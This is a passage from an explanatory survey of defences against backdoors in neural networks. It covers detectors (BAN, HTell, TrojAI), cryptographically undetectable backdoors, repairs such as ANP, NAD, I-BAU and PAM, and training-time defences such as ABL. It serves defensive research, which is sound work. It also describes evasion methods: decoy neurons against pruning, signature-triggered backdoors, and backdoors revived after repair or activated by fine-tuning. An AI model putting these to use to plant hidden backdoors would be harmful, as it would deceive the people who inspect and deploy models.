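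Unicorn flags a model if a reconstructed trigger for any label works on more than 90% of images. The Unicorn paper compares it with Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10, using 20 clean and 20 backdoored models per attack. Both classified 95% of models correctly when the trigger was a patch. When it was a photographic filter, Neural Cleanse classified 52.5% correctly and Unicorn 97.5%. For WaNet, Neural Cleanse classified 67.5% correctly and Unicorn 92.5%. Unicorn took 2.7 times as long as Neural Cleanse.

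*BAN* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) starts from the model's weights instead of the image. It slightly increases or decreases each neuron's weights and bias, choosing the changes that cause the most errors on clean images. These errors spread over many classes in a clean model, but in a backdoored model many of the wrong answers are the target label, because the changes partly activate the backdoor.

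Because the result varied between runs, they added a second step that tries to separate ordinary features from backdoor features. With g(x) as the features and h as the final layer, BAN looks for a feature mask m that minimises

L(h(m · g(x)), y) − L(h((1 − m) · g(x)), y) + λ · |m|

The features inside the mask should give the right answer, and those outside it should give the wrong one. BAN then runs the disturbed network using only the features outside the mask, and flags the model if the predictions concentrate on one label. The size penalty is essential because BTI-DBF, an earlier detector with the same formula but no penalty, tended to put every feature inside the mask, leaving nothing outside to examine. BTI-DBF missed all 20 models with the Blended backdoor until Xu and colleagues added the penalty.

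The detectors were compared on CIFAR-10, using 20 models for each attack on each of three architectures. The table combines the results for the three architectures, so each figure is the number of models flagged out of 60.

| Detector | Clean (false alarms) | BadNets | Blended | WaNet | Input-Aware | BppAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 0 | 56 | 59 | 34 | 0 | 9 |
| FeatureRE | 10 | 46 | 48 | 47 | 37 | 33 |
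| Unicorn | 20 | 49 | 55 | 55 | 44 | 40 |
| BTI-DBF with penalty | 9 | 53 | 55 | 48 | 54 | 50 |
| BAN | 0 | 59 | 55 | 59 | 59 | 58 |

Neural Cleanse did better on the two oldest attacks than the three detectors that came after it and before BAN. Xu and colleagues found that BadNets leaves a weaker trace in feature space than WaNet or Input-Aware, so methods tuned to find strong traces can miss it.

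Unicorn's false alarms are a bigger problem. It flagged a third of the clean models, compared with one in 20 in its designers' tests. A more flexible search can represent more triggers, but it can also find more ways to fool a clean model, which may be why false alarms rose along with detections. Different settings could also explain part of the gap between the two results.

BAN had no false alarms and the best overall result, although its designers ran the comparison. It doesn't need a separate search for each label, and took 56 seconds per model on CIFAR-10. BAN's designers report that it detected Adap-Blend and SSDT, an attack with image-specific triggers that work only on certain source classes. Neural Cleanse missed every SSDT model. The designers of these attacks wanted to hide the backdoor in feature space, not to make it insensitive to changes in the weights. An attack like Grond,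 which spreads the backdoor over many neurons, would test BAN more directly. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test defences against attackers who know how the defence works.

### Probing only the last layers

HTell, which Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Fast and Lightweight Backdoor Detection via Head Random Probing*, published in May, needs neither images nor a search. It examines only the head, the part of a network that turns features into a prediction. In the simplest case, the head gives class i the score

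zᵢ = wᵢ · h + bᵢ

where h is the feature vector, wᵢ the weights for the class and bᵢ a constant. For the attack to work, the score of the target class must beat all the others whenever the trigger is present. Yu and colleagues argue that training achieves this partly by enlarging the weights or the constant for that class. If so, the target class should also attract an unusual share of random feature vectors. HTell feeds such vectors into the head and checks whether one class gets abnormally strong responses.

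In tests on more than 6,000 backdoored and 700 clean models, covering 21 attacks and 14 architectures, HTell detected 99.03% of the backdoored models and wrongly flagged 2.11% of the clean ones. It took about 13 milliseconds per model, which is fast enough for a public repository to check every upload. If backdoors were rare, though, false alarms would outnumber real detections, so HTell would be more useful for choosing which models to examine further than for rejecting them outright.

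The premise can fail because a backdoor doesn't have to involve the head. An attacker could take a clean model and retrain only the layers before the head, so that triggered images produce the ordinary features of the target class. The head would then be identical to the clean model's, and no test of the head alone could tell the two models apart.

Reconstruction is still used on newer kinds of model. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026) applies it to CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, after an untrusted company has adapted it to a customer's task. The method searches for a trigger for each class, changing no pixel by more than a fixed amount, and then checks whether any class gives an abnormal result. It needs about 1,000 unlabelled images, which can come from outside the task.

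### Learning from many models: the TrojAI programme

A defender can train a classifier to recognise backdoored models instead of starting with an assumption about triggers. Each training example for this meta-classifier is a whole network, labelled clean or backdoored. The meta-classifier may use statistics of the network's weights or its responses to chosen inputs. *Universal Litmus Patterns* (Kolouri, Saha and colleagues, 2020) optimises a few input patterns so that clean and backdoored networks respond to them differently. A defender can then feed these patterns to a new network and classify it by its outputs.

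This approach assumes that the suspect model resembles the models in the collection, rather than assuming something about triggers. Weights are also hard to use as data, because reordering the neurons in a layer, along with their connections, doesn't change what the network computes. Two networks that behave identically can therefore have very different lists of weights.

The largest test of such methods was TrojAI, a programme of IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence community. It began in 2020, and *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, January 2026) presents its results. NIST and other organisations trained 19,264 models, about half of them with backdoors. The models ranged from tiny networks for security tasks to language models with 9 billion parameters.

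The programme ran in rounds, each on one type of task. Research teams received labelled models to develop a detector, which they then submitted as a sealed software package. NIST ran the detectors on hidden models, using machines with no network connection, so the teams couldn't inspect the test models or adjust their methods by hand.

Teams tried weight analysis and trigger reconstruction. Weight analysis was fast and worked best on small models when the team had similar models for reference, but it was much less effective on large models. Reese and colleagues describe reconstruction as arguably the most successful approach, and the teams that used it got acceptable results in more than half of the rounds. The table gives the best reconstruction result that Reese and colleagues list in each of several rounds. AUROC here measures how well a method separates backdoored models from clean models,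 rather than triggered inputs from clean inputs.

| Round | Models in the test set | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Image classification, June 2020 | 100 | 0.91 |
| Image classification, February 2021 | 288 | 0.93 |
| Question answering, September 2021 | 360 | 0.92 |
| Image classification, September 2022 | 216 | 0.86 |
| Object detection, February 2023 | 185 | 0.93 |
| Network traffic, February 2024 | 48 | 0.71 |
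| Language models, April 2024 | 12 | 1.00 |

An AUROC of 0.91 means that, given one clean model and one backdoored model, the detector ranks the clean one as more suspicious about one time in eleven, so it is far from reliable. The perfect score for language models was measured on only 12 test models, and Reese and colleagues still regard backdoors in language models as an unsolved problem.

Some detectors were also badly overconfident. In August 2020, one team's detector had an AUROC of 0.71, so it ranked the models somewhat better than chance, but its cross-entropy was 6.19. Cross-entropy penalises confident wrong answers, and a detector that always gave a probability of 50% would have done much better, scoring 0.69.

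False positives were a major problem throughout. A pattern that causes many errors may be a backdoor, an adversarial patch or a sign that the model is badly trained. The organisers therefore made their models as accurate and as resistant to adversarial examples as they reasonably could. This was sensible for a test of backdoor detection, but public repositories also contain badly trained models, so detectors may raise more false alarms there.

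Reese and colleagues also found that clean models often contain natural backdoors, which they call "natural trojans". A method that worked well for one kind of task often failed on another until its designers had done much more work on it. The researchers' main practical conclusion is that no single safeguard is sufficient. They advise organisations to check where data and models come from, test models before deployment and monitor them in use.

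One team, from Indiana University, studied why some backdoors are harder to detect. In its analysis, a backdoored model's behaviour can differ more from normal when the trigger works on a larger share of inputs. A backdoor that also responds to inexact copies of its trigger affects more inputs, so an attacker can make the backdoor harder to detect by having it respond only to a very exact trigger.

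### Backdoors that no efficient test can find

Goldwasser et al. (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can make some backdoors undetectable, provided that certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Cryptographic Backdoor for Neural Networks* (Ngo, Chattopadhyay and Maitra, 2025) explains the two definitions of undetectability. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that only queries the model can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one. It is white-box undetectable if this remains true when the algorithm can also read the weights, architecture and training data.

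The black-box proof uses digital signatures. The owner of a secret key can sign a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signature. Nobody can feasibly forge a signature without the secret key. The attacker treats one part of each input as a message and another part as its signature, and adds a component to the model to check whether the two match. On ordinary inputs they don't, so the classifier answers normally. To use the backdoor, the attacker signs the message and changes the input slightly to include the signature, which makes the component override the classifier.

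To activate this backdoor, an inspector would have to forge a signature. With a signature scheme of standard strength, this would take about 2¹²⁸ steps, far more than any computer can perform. Every query the inspector can realistically make therefore gets the same answer from the backdoored model as from the clean one. Trigger reconstruction doesn't help, because each message needs its own signature and a nearly correct signature is no better than a random one. Even someone who has seen the attacker's triggered inputs can't make new ones. No amount of querying can therefore prove that a model from an untrusted supplier is clean.

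Ngo and colleagues built a version for image classifiers that hides the message and signature in the lowest bits of certain pixels, so no colour value changes by more than one step. The signature checker is a separate component next to the network, so someone who examined the model's structure could find it. The trigger is also fragile, because saving the image as a JPEG would probably change some of the hidden bits and make the signature invalid.

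Goldwasser and her co-authors used a simpler kind of model to hide a backdoor from someone who can read the weights. The model's first layer has fixed random weights, and training adjusts only the next layer. A malicious trainer follows the same procedure but draws the first layer's weights from a distribution with a secret structure. Someone who knows the secret can change the model's answer by slightly altering almost any input. To anyone else, the weights look like ordinary random numbers, and an efficient test that could tell the difference would also solve a problem related to those that modern encryption relies on.

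This white-box proof doesn't cover deep networks in which training adjusts every layer, such as the ResNets in most backdoor experiments. It also requires the attacker to choose the random numbers, so a user could block this attack by supplying them and checking that the trainer used them. The proofs show that undetectable backdoors exist, but they don't show that BadNets or WaNet is undetectable. Detectors can still be useful against ordinary attacks, but a clean result can't rule out a more sophisticated one.

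Nor do the proofs rule out removing a backdoor that nobody can detect. In 2024, Goldwasser and another group of co-authors showed how to do this when the correct answers follow a simple mathematical rule. Suppose the correct answer is a linear function f, with no constant term, and the model computes it correctly on nearly all inputs. Instead of asking for f(x) directly, the user picks a random r and calculates

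f(x) = f(x + r) − f(r)

If r is random enough, neither query contains the attacker's trigger, even if x does. Both answers are therefore probably correct, and the user can repeat the calculation with other values of r to be more certain. Reese and colleagues cite work by Goldwasser and colleagues as evidence that mitigation could avoid some of the difficulties of perfect detection. But the method works only if the user knows what kind of rule the correct answers follow, and nobody knows such a rule for labelling photographs.

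## Removing a backdoor from a trained model

Since Goldwasser's correction method can't clean an image classifier, a user who suspects a backdoor has to repair the model by changing its weights or removing some of its neurons. Training a replacement from scratch would be safer, but the user often lacks the computing power and typically has only a few hundred to a few thousand clean images. A repair should bring the attack success rate (ASR) close to zero without lowering clean accuracy much.

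Every repair method relies on assumptions about where the backdoor is in the model and what would remove it. The original results for the main methods date from 2018 to 2023, and later experiments contradict several of those results.

### Fine-tuning: overwriting the backdoor

The simplest repair is to continue training briefly on clean data, in the hope that it overwrites the backdoor. Liu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2018) tested this on three backdoored networks in *Fine-Pruning*. The attack success rate fell from 100% to 0% in a face recogniser with a sunglasses trigger, but only from 77% to 43.5% in a spoken-digit recogniser and from 99.1% to 92.1% in a traffic-sign detector.

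Their explanation is that the neurons that respond to the trigger are inactive on clean inputs. Training changes a neuron's weights only if at least one example activates it, so training on clean data leaves the backdoor neurons unchanged.

### Fine-pruning: removing idle neurons

If the backdoor lives in idle neurons, the user can remove them before fine-tuning. Liu and colleagues' method has four steps:

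1. Run clean inputs through the network and record the average output of each neuron in the last convolutional layer. (A "neuron" here is a whole channel.)
2. Remove neurons one at a time, starting with the least active.
3. Stop when accuracy on clean inputs falls below a chosen threshold.
4. Fine-tune the remaining network to recover the lost accuracy.

This reduced the ASR to 0% for faces, 2.0% for speech and 28.8% for traffic signs, and clean accuracy never fell by more than 0.2 percentage points. The traffic-sign attack was harder to stop because any wrong answer counted as a success. In these networks, the ASR dropped only after 68% to 82% of the layer's neurons had been pruned, and the user can't see when the backdoor has gone.

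The same researchers also designed a pruning-aware attack, which keeps the backdoor out of the idle neurons that pruning removes. The attacker prunes the idle neurons, trains the backdoor into the remaining ones, and then restores the idle neurons as decoys. When the researchers pruned the attacked face recogniser, clean accuracy fell below 23% before the ASR dropped at all. Fine-tuning is more useful against this attack, because clean inputs now activate the neurons that carry the backdoor. Fine-pruning still reduced the ASR to 0% for faces and speech, and to 36.6% for signs.

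*Handcrafted Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2021) tested an attacker who edits weights directly and avoids filters that are inactive on clean images. After fine-pruning had lowered accuracy by five points, the attack success rate was still at least 81%. On CIFAR-10, ordinary backdoors made by data poisoning kept even higher success rates of 93% to 98%, so fine-pruning failed in that test whether or not the attacker had planned for it.

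### ANP: removing sensitive neurons

Wu and Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Neuron Pruning Purifies Backdoored Deep Models*, relied on backdoored networks' sensitivity to weight changes, which BAN later used for detection. When they scaled each neuron's weights and bias slightly up or down to cause as many errors as possible, backdoored networks broke down sooner than clean ones.

Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) gives every neuron a mask value m between 0 and 1 and looks for the masks that minimise

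α · L(m · w, b) + (1 − α) · max L((m + δ) · w, (1 + ξ) · b)

Here w and b are the weights and constants, and δ and ξ are the harmful changes, limited to ±0.4 in the main experiments. The first term keeps the pruned network accurate, and the second keeps it stable under the worst changes. All masks start at 1. In each round the method takes one step towards the worst δ and ξ, then adjusts the masks to reduce the combined error. After 2,000 rounds it removes every neuron with a mask below 0.2, without fine-tuning.

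Adversarial neuron pruning (ANP) learns one mask per neuron. An 18-layer ResNet has about 11 million weights but only 4,810 neurons, so there are few masks to learn and a small clean dataset is enough. With 500 CIFAR-10 images, ANP reduced the attack success rate to below 1% for five of six attacks and to 3.98% for the sixth, the label-consistent attack. Clean accuracy fell by an average of 1.47 percentage points.

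The premise fails if no small group of neurons is unusually sensitive, which is what Grond is designed to achieve.

### FT-SAM: shrinking large weights

Zhu, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Enhancing Fine-Tuning Based Backdoor Defense with Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, offered another reason why fine-tuning fails. They fine-tuned a network with the Blended backdoor for 100 passes over 5% of its clean training data, and the ASR fell only from 97.71% to 82.22%. The network already classified these images well, so the gradients were tiny and the weights barely moved.

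They also noticed that neurons involved in the backdoor tend to have large weights. Their method, FT-SAM, therefore fine-tunes the network from a deliberately worsened position:

minimise over w: max L(w + ε), where ‖ε / |w|‖ ≤ ρ

The division by |w| allows bigger changes to bigger weights. For each batch of clean images, the method

1. computes the gradient g of the error at the current weights;
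2. shifts each weight in the direction that increases the error, by an amount proportional to w² · g;
3. computes a new gradient at the shifted weights, where the error is larger;
4. applies this gradient to the original weights.

If two weights are 4 and 1 and have the same gradient, step 2 shifts the first 16 times as far as the second. The repair therefore acts most strongly on large weights.

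With 5% of the CIFAR-10 training data, or 2,500 images, the average attack success rate (ASR) over ten attacks fell from 95.71% to 2.47%. Average clean accuracy rose from 91.24% to 92.10%, mainly because two clean-label attacks had damaged the original models. In the same experiments, ordinary fine-tuning left an average ASR of 38.81%.

### NAD: copying a teacher's attention

Neural attention distillation (NAD) assumes that the backdoor shows in which parts of an image the network responds to. In a backdoored network, the layers respond strongly to the area around the trigger. Li, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Attention Distillation*, measured this with an attention map, which adds up the squared outputs of all the channels at each position:

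A(F) = Σ |Fᵢ|²

The user first fine-tunes a copy of the suspect model on clean images. This copy is the teacher, and the original model is the student. The student then trains on the same images to minimise

L(f(x), y) + β · Σ ‖ A_T / ‖A_T‖ − A_S / ‖A_S‖ ‖

The second term compares the maps of teacher and student after each group of layers.

With 5% of the clean training data, Neural Attention Distillation (NAD) lowered the average attack success rate over six attacks from 99.04% to 7.22%, while clean accuracy fell from 83.50% to 80.83%. With 1% of the data, the attack success rate was 35.93%.

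This method's success is surprising because the teacher comes from the same backdoored model, and fine-tuning alone left an average ASR of 37.36%. Li and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning weakens the response to the trigger and that copying the maps weakens it further. They also found that the student can copy too much of the teacher if training runs too long. Li and colleagues chose a different weight β for each attack, which a real defender couldn't do, though they suggest raising β until clean accuracy falls too far.

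In *Eliminating Backdoor Triggers for Deep Neural Networks Using Attention Relation Graph Distillation*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2022) found that backdoor attacks still had a considerable success rate after neural attention distillation (NAD). Their version also matches the relations between attention maps from different layers.

### I-BAU and SAU: unlearning whatever fools the model

I-BAU makes no assumption about particular neurons. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Unlearning of Backdoors via Implicit Hypergradient*, treat the trigger as an unknown change δ of limited size that fools the model on every image:

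minimise over θ: max over ‖δ‖ ≤ C: (1/n) Σ L(f_θ(xᵢ + δ), yᵢ)

I-BAU removes a backdoor by solving two nested problems. The inner problem is to find the single change that causes the most errors across a set of clean images. The outer problem is to adjust the model's weights so that it labels the changed images correctly. Neural Cleanse can also repair a model by reconstructing a trigger and training against it, but it treats the two problems separately and has to search one label at a time. I-BAU doesn't require the target label and can handle many targets at once.

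Simply alternating between the two parts gave erratic results over 20 runs. The worst δ depends on the weights, so it moves whenever they change, and the simple method ignores this. I-BAU estimates the movement and includes it in the gradient:

total gradient = direct effect of θ + (change in δ as θ changes) × (effect of δ on the error)

In each round it finds an approximate δ, computes this total and updates the weights.

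With 5,000 clean images, I-BAU reduced the attack success rate (ASR) of seven single-target attacks on CIFAR-10 to between 3.42% and 18.30%. Zeng and colleagues regard an ASR of about 10% as equivalent to random guessing. Against one trigger, I-BAU also worked with only 100 clean images, reducing the ASR from 99.96% to 4.00%, but accuracy fell from 84.92% to 76.9%. A single round was often enough, and repairs took about seven seconds on average.

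The formula describes a fixed pattern added to the image, whereas WaNet warps the image. I-BAU still reduced WaNet's ASR to 0.88% in the FT-SAM experiments. It left the label-consistent attack with an ASR of 18.99% and lowered average accuracy by about three points.

Shared adversarial unlearning (SAU) uses adversarial examples for individual images. It looks for examples that the backdoored model and the model being repaired misclassify in the same way, because these are the most likely to exploit the backdoor. It then trains the model being repaired to stop making the shared mistake.

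### The same repair in different experiments

The table gives the ASR remaining after repair, as reported in four papers for the Blended attack on CIFAR-10. A dash means the paper's main comparison did not include the method.

| Repair | Li and colleagues, 2021 | Wu and Wang, 2021 | Zeng and colleagues, 2021 | Zhu and colleagues, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 2,500 | 500 | 5,000 | 2,500 |
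| Fine-tuning | 36.6% | 47.2% | – | 82.2% |
| Fine-pruning | 93.6% | 65.4% | 89.8% | 8.3% |
| NAD | 4.0% | – | 13.0% | 55.0% |
| ANP | – | 0.5% | – | 57.4% |
| I-BAU | – | – | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| FT-SAM | – | – | – | 4.9% |

NAD and ANP did far better in their original papers than in the 2023 comparison. The gap is especially large for ANP against the SIG attack, where the attack success rate was 0.28% in the original paper and 97.24% in 2023. The networks, poisoning rates and settings varied, so the gap need not mean that anyone made a mistake, but the original results are a poor guide to how a method will perform elsewhere.

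Li and colleagues used a narrow network, which may explain some of the differences. Its last convolutional layer had few neurons, and they think most of those neurons served both the backdoor and the normal task. If so, fine-pruning can't separate the two.

Adversarial Neuron Pruning (ANP) is sensitive to its settings. Wu and Wang describe it as stable over a wide range of settings, but when they searched for the worst weight changes in ten steps instead of one, the attack success rate (ASR) for the Blended attack rose from 0.46% to 31.34%, because too many neurons looked suspicious. Using BackdoorBench, Wu and colleagues found that the settings of pruning methods strongly affect ASR and clean accuracy.

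### Why more poison can make a repair easier

A backdoor can be easier to remove when the attacker has poisoned more of the data. Wu and colleagues tested fine-tuning, fine-pruning, NAD and Neural Cleanse on CIFAR-10 at poisoning rates from 0.1% to 10%. As the rate increased, the ASR after repair usually rose at first and then fell sharply.

When they examined the label-consistent attack more closely, they found that fine-tuning changed the neurons' average activations much more at a 10% poisoning rate than at 5%. They suggest this is because the model fits clean images less well at 10%, which gives it more mistakes to learn from. It made about 200 mistakes on the 2,500 images used for the repair, compared with about 25 at 5%.

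This agrees with the tiny gradients in the FT-SAM study, but the label-consistent attack is unusual because a 10% poisoning rate means every training image in the target class is poisoned. Many of the 200 mistakes may therefore be clean images of that class, and learning to recognise them without the trigger would directly weaken the backdoor. The explanation may be less complete for dirty-label attacks, where the model still sees clean images of the target class during training.

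ANP and I-BAU worked fairly well at all five poisoning rates, with a few exceptions. Against SIG, ANP removed 328 neurons at a 5% rate and 466 at 10%, probably because the neurons responsible for a stronger backdoor are easier to identify.

### Where the clean images come from

To repair a downloaded model, a user may have to collect clean images from somewhere other than the original dataset. *Rethinking Backdoor Repair Evaluation* (Song, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 study by Wei and colleagues, which found that the success of a repair can vary substantially with the source and distribution of these images. Most of the original experiments used clean images from the same collection as the training data, so they tested a favourable case.

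Fine-tuning may also work better on images the model has not already seen. A model makes more mistakes on new images, which gives fine-tuning more to correct. Wu and Wang fine-tuned on 500 images kept out of training, which reduced the ASR of Blended to 47.2%. In the FT-SAM study, fine-tuning on 2,500 images from the training set reduced it only to 82.2%. The two experiments also differed in other ways, including the learning rate. When Wu and Wang doubled theirs, the ASR fell to 10.2%, but accuracy dropped from 94.8% to 89.0%.

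Some edits to the images before training can also ruin a repair. NAD's standard procedure flips images at random, which is harmless for frogs and ships. But a flipped traffic sign may mean something else or nothing, and Zeng and colleagues found that NAD reduced clean accuracy on GTSRB from about 98% to between 10% and 48%.

### Backdoors that come back

A low ASR after repair shows that the original trigger no longer works. The network may still contain most of the backdoor.

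Min, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, repaired models with five methods, including ANP, I-BAU and FT-SAM, and then briefly retrained them on 1,000 images, a few of which carried the trigger and the target label. The average ASR recovered by about 82 percentage points after ANP and about 85 after FST, which resets the final layer and moves it away from its old weights. Models that had never had a backdoor kept a low ASR after the same retraining, so the repaired models must have retained something that helped them relearn the backdoor.

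Min and colleagues also fine-tuned backdoored models on images with the real trigger and correct labels. This reduced the average ASR on CIFAR-10 to 1.34%, and it rose to only 2.22% after the retraining. The result shows that a more lasting repair is possible, although a defender wouldn't normally have the trigger.

Retraining requires access to the weights, so they also tested small changes to triggered inputs. These raised the ASR of repaired models by 66 points on average and had little effect on clean models. The result for clean models is weaker than it looks, because the search for these changes penalised any that worked on a thoroughly repaired model, which was used in place of a clean one. The average ASR was 32.1% when the attacker prepared the changes for one repair method and the defender had used another.

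Zhu, Liang and Wu (2024), in *Breaking the False Sense of Security in Backdoor Defense through Re-Activation Attack*, compared how neurons respond to triggered images before and after repair. Their score is 1 if the relevant neurons respond as they did in the backdoored model and 0 if they respond as in a clean one. The score stayed high after most repairs, even when the ASR was near zero. They then slightly adjusted the original triggers. The table gives average ASRs for seven attacks on CIFAR-10.

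| Repair | Original trigger | Adjusted trigger, attacker knows the weights | Adjusted trigger, attacker can only query |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | 57.2% | 97.6% | 71.6% |
| NAD | 29.0% | 97.2% | 54.0% |
| I-BAU | 6.8% | 84.8% | 60.3% |
| FT-SAM | 4.3% | 96.0% | 75.1% |
| SAU | 2.1% | 91.5% | 43.2% |
| FST | 2.4% | 96.5% | 55.3% |

SAU resisted best when the attacker could only send queries, and was among the methods with the lowest scores for remaining backdoor activity.

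These figures overstate the role of the old backdoor. The same search on clean CIFAR-10 models gave an ASR of 85.0% with access to the weights, compared with an average of 93.9% for repaired models. With queries only, the rates were 57.0% for clean models and 59.9% for repaired ones. Much of the success on CIFAR-10 therefore comes from ordinary adversarial patterns, which need no backdoor. The evidence for the old backdoor's role is stronger on Tiny ImageNet, where the rates with access to the weights were 39.8% for clean models and 71.0% for repaired ones.

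Min and colleagues' retraining experiment is the more convincing evidence that backdoors lie dormant, because clean models did not behave the same way. This finding matters most for a user who repairs a model and later trains it further on data an attacker can influence.

*Unlearn to Relearn Backdoors* (2024) describes a backdoor that doesn't respond even to its own trigger when the user receives the model. A routine update, such as fine-tuning, later activates it. Fine-tuning is also the simplest way to repair a backdoored model, so trying to remove this backdoor may activate it.

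### Repairs designed to last

Zhu, Liang and Wu considered adding random noise to every input to disturb an attacker's adjusted triggers. A little noise barely helped. The adjusted triggers still worked on 57% to 75% of images even when there was enough noise to reduce clean accuracy to about 70% or less.

Min and colleagues looked for the reason why some repairs don't last. They mixed the weights of the backdoored model, W₀, and the repaired model, W₁, in different proportions:

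(1 − t) · W₀ + t · W₁

For most repair methods, the attack success rate rose back above 20% once the backdoored model made up somewhat more than half of the mixture. After fine-tuning with the real trigger, the rate stayed low until the backdoored model's share exceeded 80%. The researchers concluded that ordinary repairs stop as soon as the trigger fails, when the weights are still close to those of the backdoored model.

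Their answer is path-aware minimisation (PAM), which tries to move the model further away. It needs clean images and a set of images with a reconstructed trigger and correct labels, which it gets from BTI-DBF. Starting from the backdoored model, PAM repeats these steps:

1. Find the direction from the current weights W back to the original weights, d = W₀ − W.
2. Take a temporary step of length ρ in that direction, to W + ρ · d / ‖d‖, where the backdoor is stronger.
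3. Compute the gradient of the error there.
4. Use that gradient to update W.

Like PAM, FT-SAM computes its gradient at temporarily shifted weights, but it shifts them in whichever direction increases the error, while PAM shifts them towards the known backdoored model.

With an 18-layer ResNet and a 5% poisoning rate on CIFAR-10, PAM left an average ASR of 2.24%, which rose only to 4.55% after retraining. Clean accuracy fell from 94.57% to 92.68%. PAM did less well on Tiny ImageNet, where the ASR was 7.48% after retraining and accuracy fell by almost five points. Min and colleagues describe the ASR after retraining as below 4.5% on all three datasets they used, but their own figures for CIFAR-10 and Tiny ImageNet are higher. They also chose different values of ρ for different attacks on CIFAR-10, although the results changed little once ρ was above 0.3. PAM depends on a reasonable reconstruction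 of the trigger, and fine-tuning on the reconstructed images alone did not produce a lasting repair.

Song and colleagues describe several newer methods. TSBD makes the model unlearn clean data and uses the resulting weight changes to identify parameters that belong to the backdoor. It then resets those parameters and fine-tunes the model. PGBD penalises changes in the network's activations that lead towards the target class. UPGP combines unlearning with limits on the direction of each weight update, to protect the model's performance on its normal task.

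D3 pushes the model away from its original backdoored weights, much as PAM does. In one test on CIFAR-100, it reduced the ASR of an Input-Aware backdoor to 0.05% and raised average clean accuracy by 0.72 points, although accuracy fell on some individual classes. If Min and colleagues' explanation is right, moving away from the old weights should make the backdoor harder to recover. The low ASR alone can't confirm this, because models treated with FST also had a low ASR before retraining restored their backdoors.

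## Training a clean model on poisoned data

Retraining revived many of the backdoors that repairs had seemed to remove. A developer who trains their own model can instead try to stop the backdoor from forming. The developer controls the training process but can't trust the data, and may have no clean images.

Several methods assume that a network learns a backdoor faster than its real task. To recognise ships, it has to learn many shapes, angles and backgrounds, whereas a trigger is often a single pattern that always comes with the same label. Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Anti-Backdoor Learning* by poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with each of nine attacks and tracking the training error on clean and poisoned images separately. The error on poisoned images fell faster for all nine attacks, and for six it was almost zero after two passes through the data.

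### ABL: isolating examples, then unlearning them

The obvious response is to discard the images whose error falls first, but some poisoned images keep a high error for a while, and many easy clean images soon reach a low one. When Li and colleagues picked the 1% of CIFAR-10 images with the lowest error after 20 passes, only 26% of them carried the BadNets trigger. Their method, Anti-Backdoor Learning (ABL), widens the gap before it picks any images:

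1. For 20 passes, train with the modified error sign(ℓ − γ) · ℓ, where ℓ is an image's usual error and γ is 0.5. This lowers an image's error while it is above 0.5 and pushes it back up when it falls below.
2. Isolate the 1% of images with the lowest error.
3. Train normally on all the images for 60 passes, to recover clean accuracy.
4. For 20 more passes, at a very low learning rate, minimise the average error on the other images minus the average error on the isolated ones.

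In the first step, the error on clean images stays near 0.5, which corresponds to about 61% confidence in the label, while the error on poisoned images falls below that because the network learns them so quickly. With this change, every isolated image in the BadNets test was poisoned.

The last step, unlearning, lets ABL work with such a small isolated set. At a 10% poisoning rate, CIFAR-10 contains 5,000 poisoned images, of which ABL isolates 500 and leaves 4,500 in the training data. When Li and colleagues discarded the 500 and retrained from scratch, the ASR stayed at 100%. Unlearning them instead reduced it to 3.04%. The model learns the same link between trigger and label from all 5,000 images, so training against it on a few of them weakens it for the rest.

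ABL lowered the average ASR across ten attacks on CIFAR-10 from 97.73% to 7.69%. Average clean accuracy was 84.76%, slightly above the 83.55% of the undefended models. ABL worked against BadNets even when 70% of the images were poisoned, but Blended still had an ASR of 62.28% at that rate.

Very low poisoning rates cause a different problem. If an attacker poisons 150 images and ABL isolates 500, at least 350 of those are clean, and the last step trains the network to misclassify them. ABL did well at a 1% poisoning rate, where the number of poisoned images equals the number isolated.

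### Attacks that a network learns more slowly

Three of the nine attacks took more than two passes to learn: SIG, feature collision and the latent backdoor attack, which ties the trigger to features inside the network. Despite this slower learning, all three ended with an ASR below 0.1% against ABL in Li and colleagues' own tests. The composite attack, which uses a combination of ordinary objects as its trigger, had the highest ASR, at 29.81%.

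Later results for ABL are less favourable. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* reports that SIG had an ASR of 97.6% on CIFAR-100 and 100% on GTSRB after ABL. Li and colleagues had reported 5.13% for SIG on GTSRB with the same architecture. The Input-Aware attack also had a high ASR after ABL, at 94.2% on CIFAR-10.

In the 2026 experiments, models took more passes to learn the Input-Aware and WaNet backdoors because these attacks add correctly labelled images that carry a wrong trigger. Li and colleagues made their Input-Aware images with a ready-made trigger generator and may have left out these extra images, which would help explain why they measured an ASR of only 18.46%.

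Causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD), from 2023, relies on the same difference in speed. It trains one network for only a few passes, so that it learns mainly the backdoor, and then trains a second network while penalising features that share information with the first network's. Backdoors that are learned slowly are a problem here too, because the first network may not learn them in so few passes. On CIFAR-10, WaNet still had an ASR of 79.7% against CBD.

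*Towards Backdoor Stealthiness in Model Parameter Space* describes confusion training, which finds poisoned images by disrupting the real task. The defender mixes in batches of clean images with random labels, which prevents the network from learning the real task but leaves the link between trigger and target intact. Any training image whose label the network still predicts is then suspected of being poisoned. Unlike ABL, which relies on the network learning the backdoor faster than the real task, confusion training requires some clean images.

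### DBD: learning features without labels

Decoupling-based backdoor defence (DBD) has a different premise, that a backdoor forms because ordinary training learns features and labels together. Huang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Defense via Decoupling the Training Process*, found that poisoned images formed their own cluster after ordinary training, but lay near images of their true class when the network had learned its features without labels. DBD therefore trains in three stages:

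1. Remove all the labels and train the feature layers by self-supervised learning. The network sees two randomly cropped and recoloured versions of each image and learns to give them similar features, and to give different images different ones.
2. Freeze these layers and train only the final layers, using all the labels. Keep the half of the images with the lowest error as "credible".
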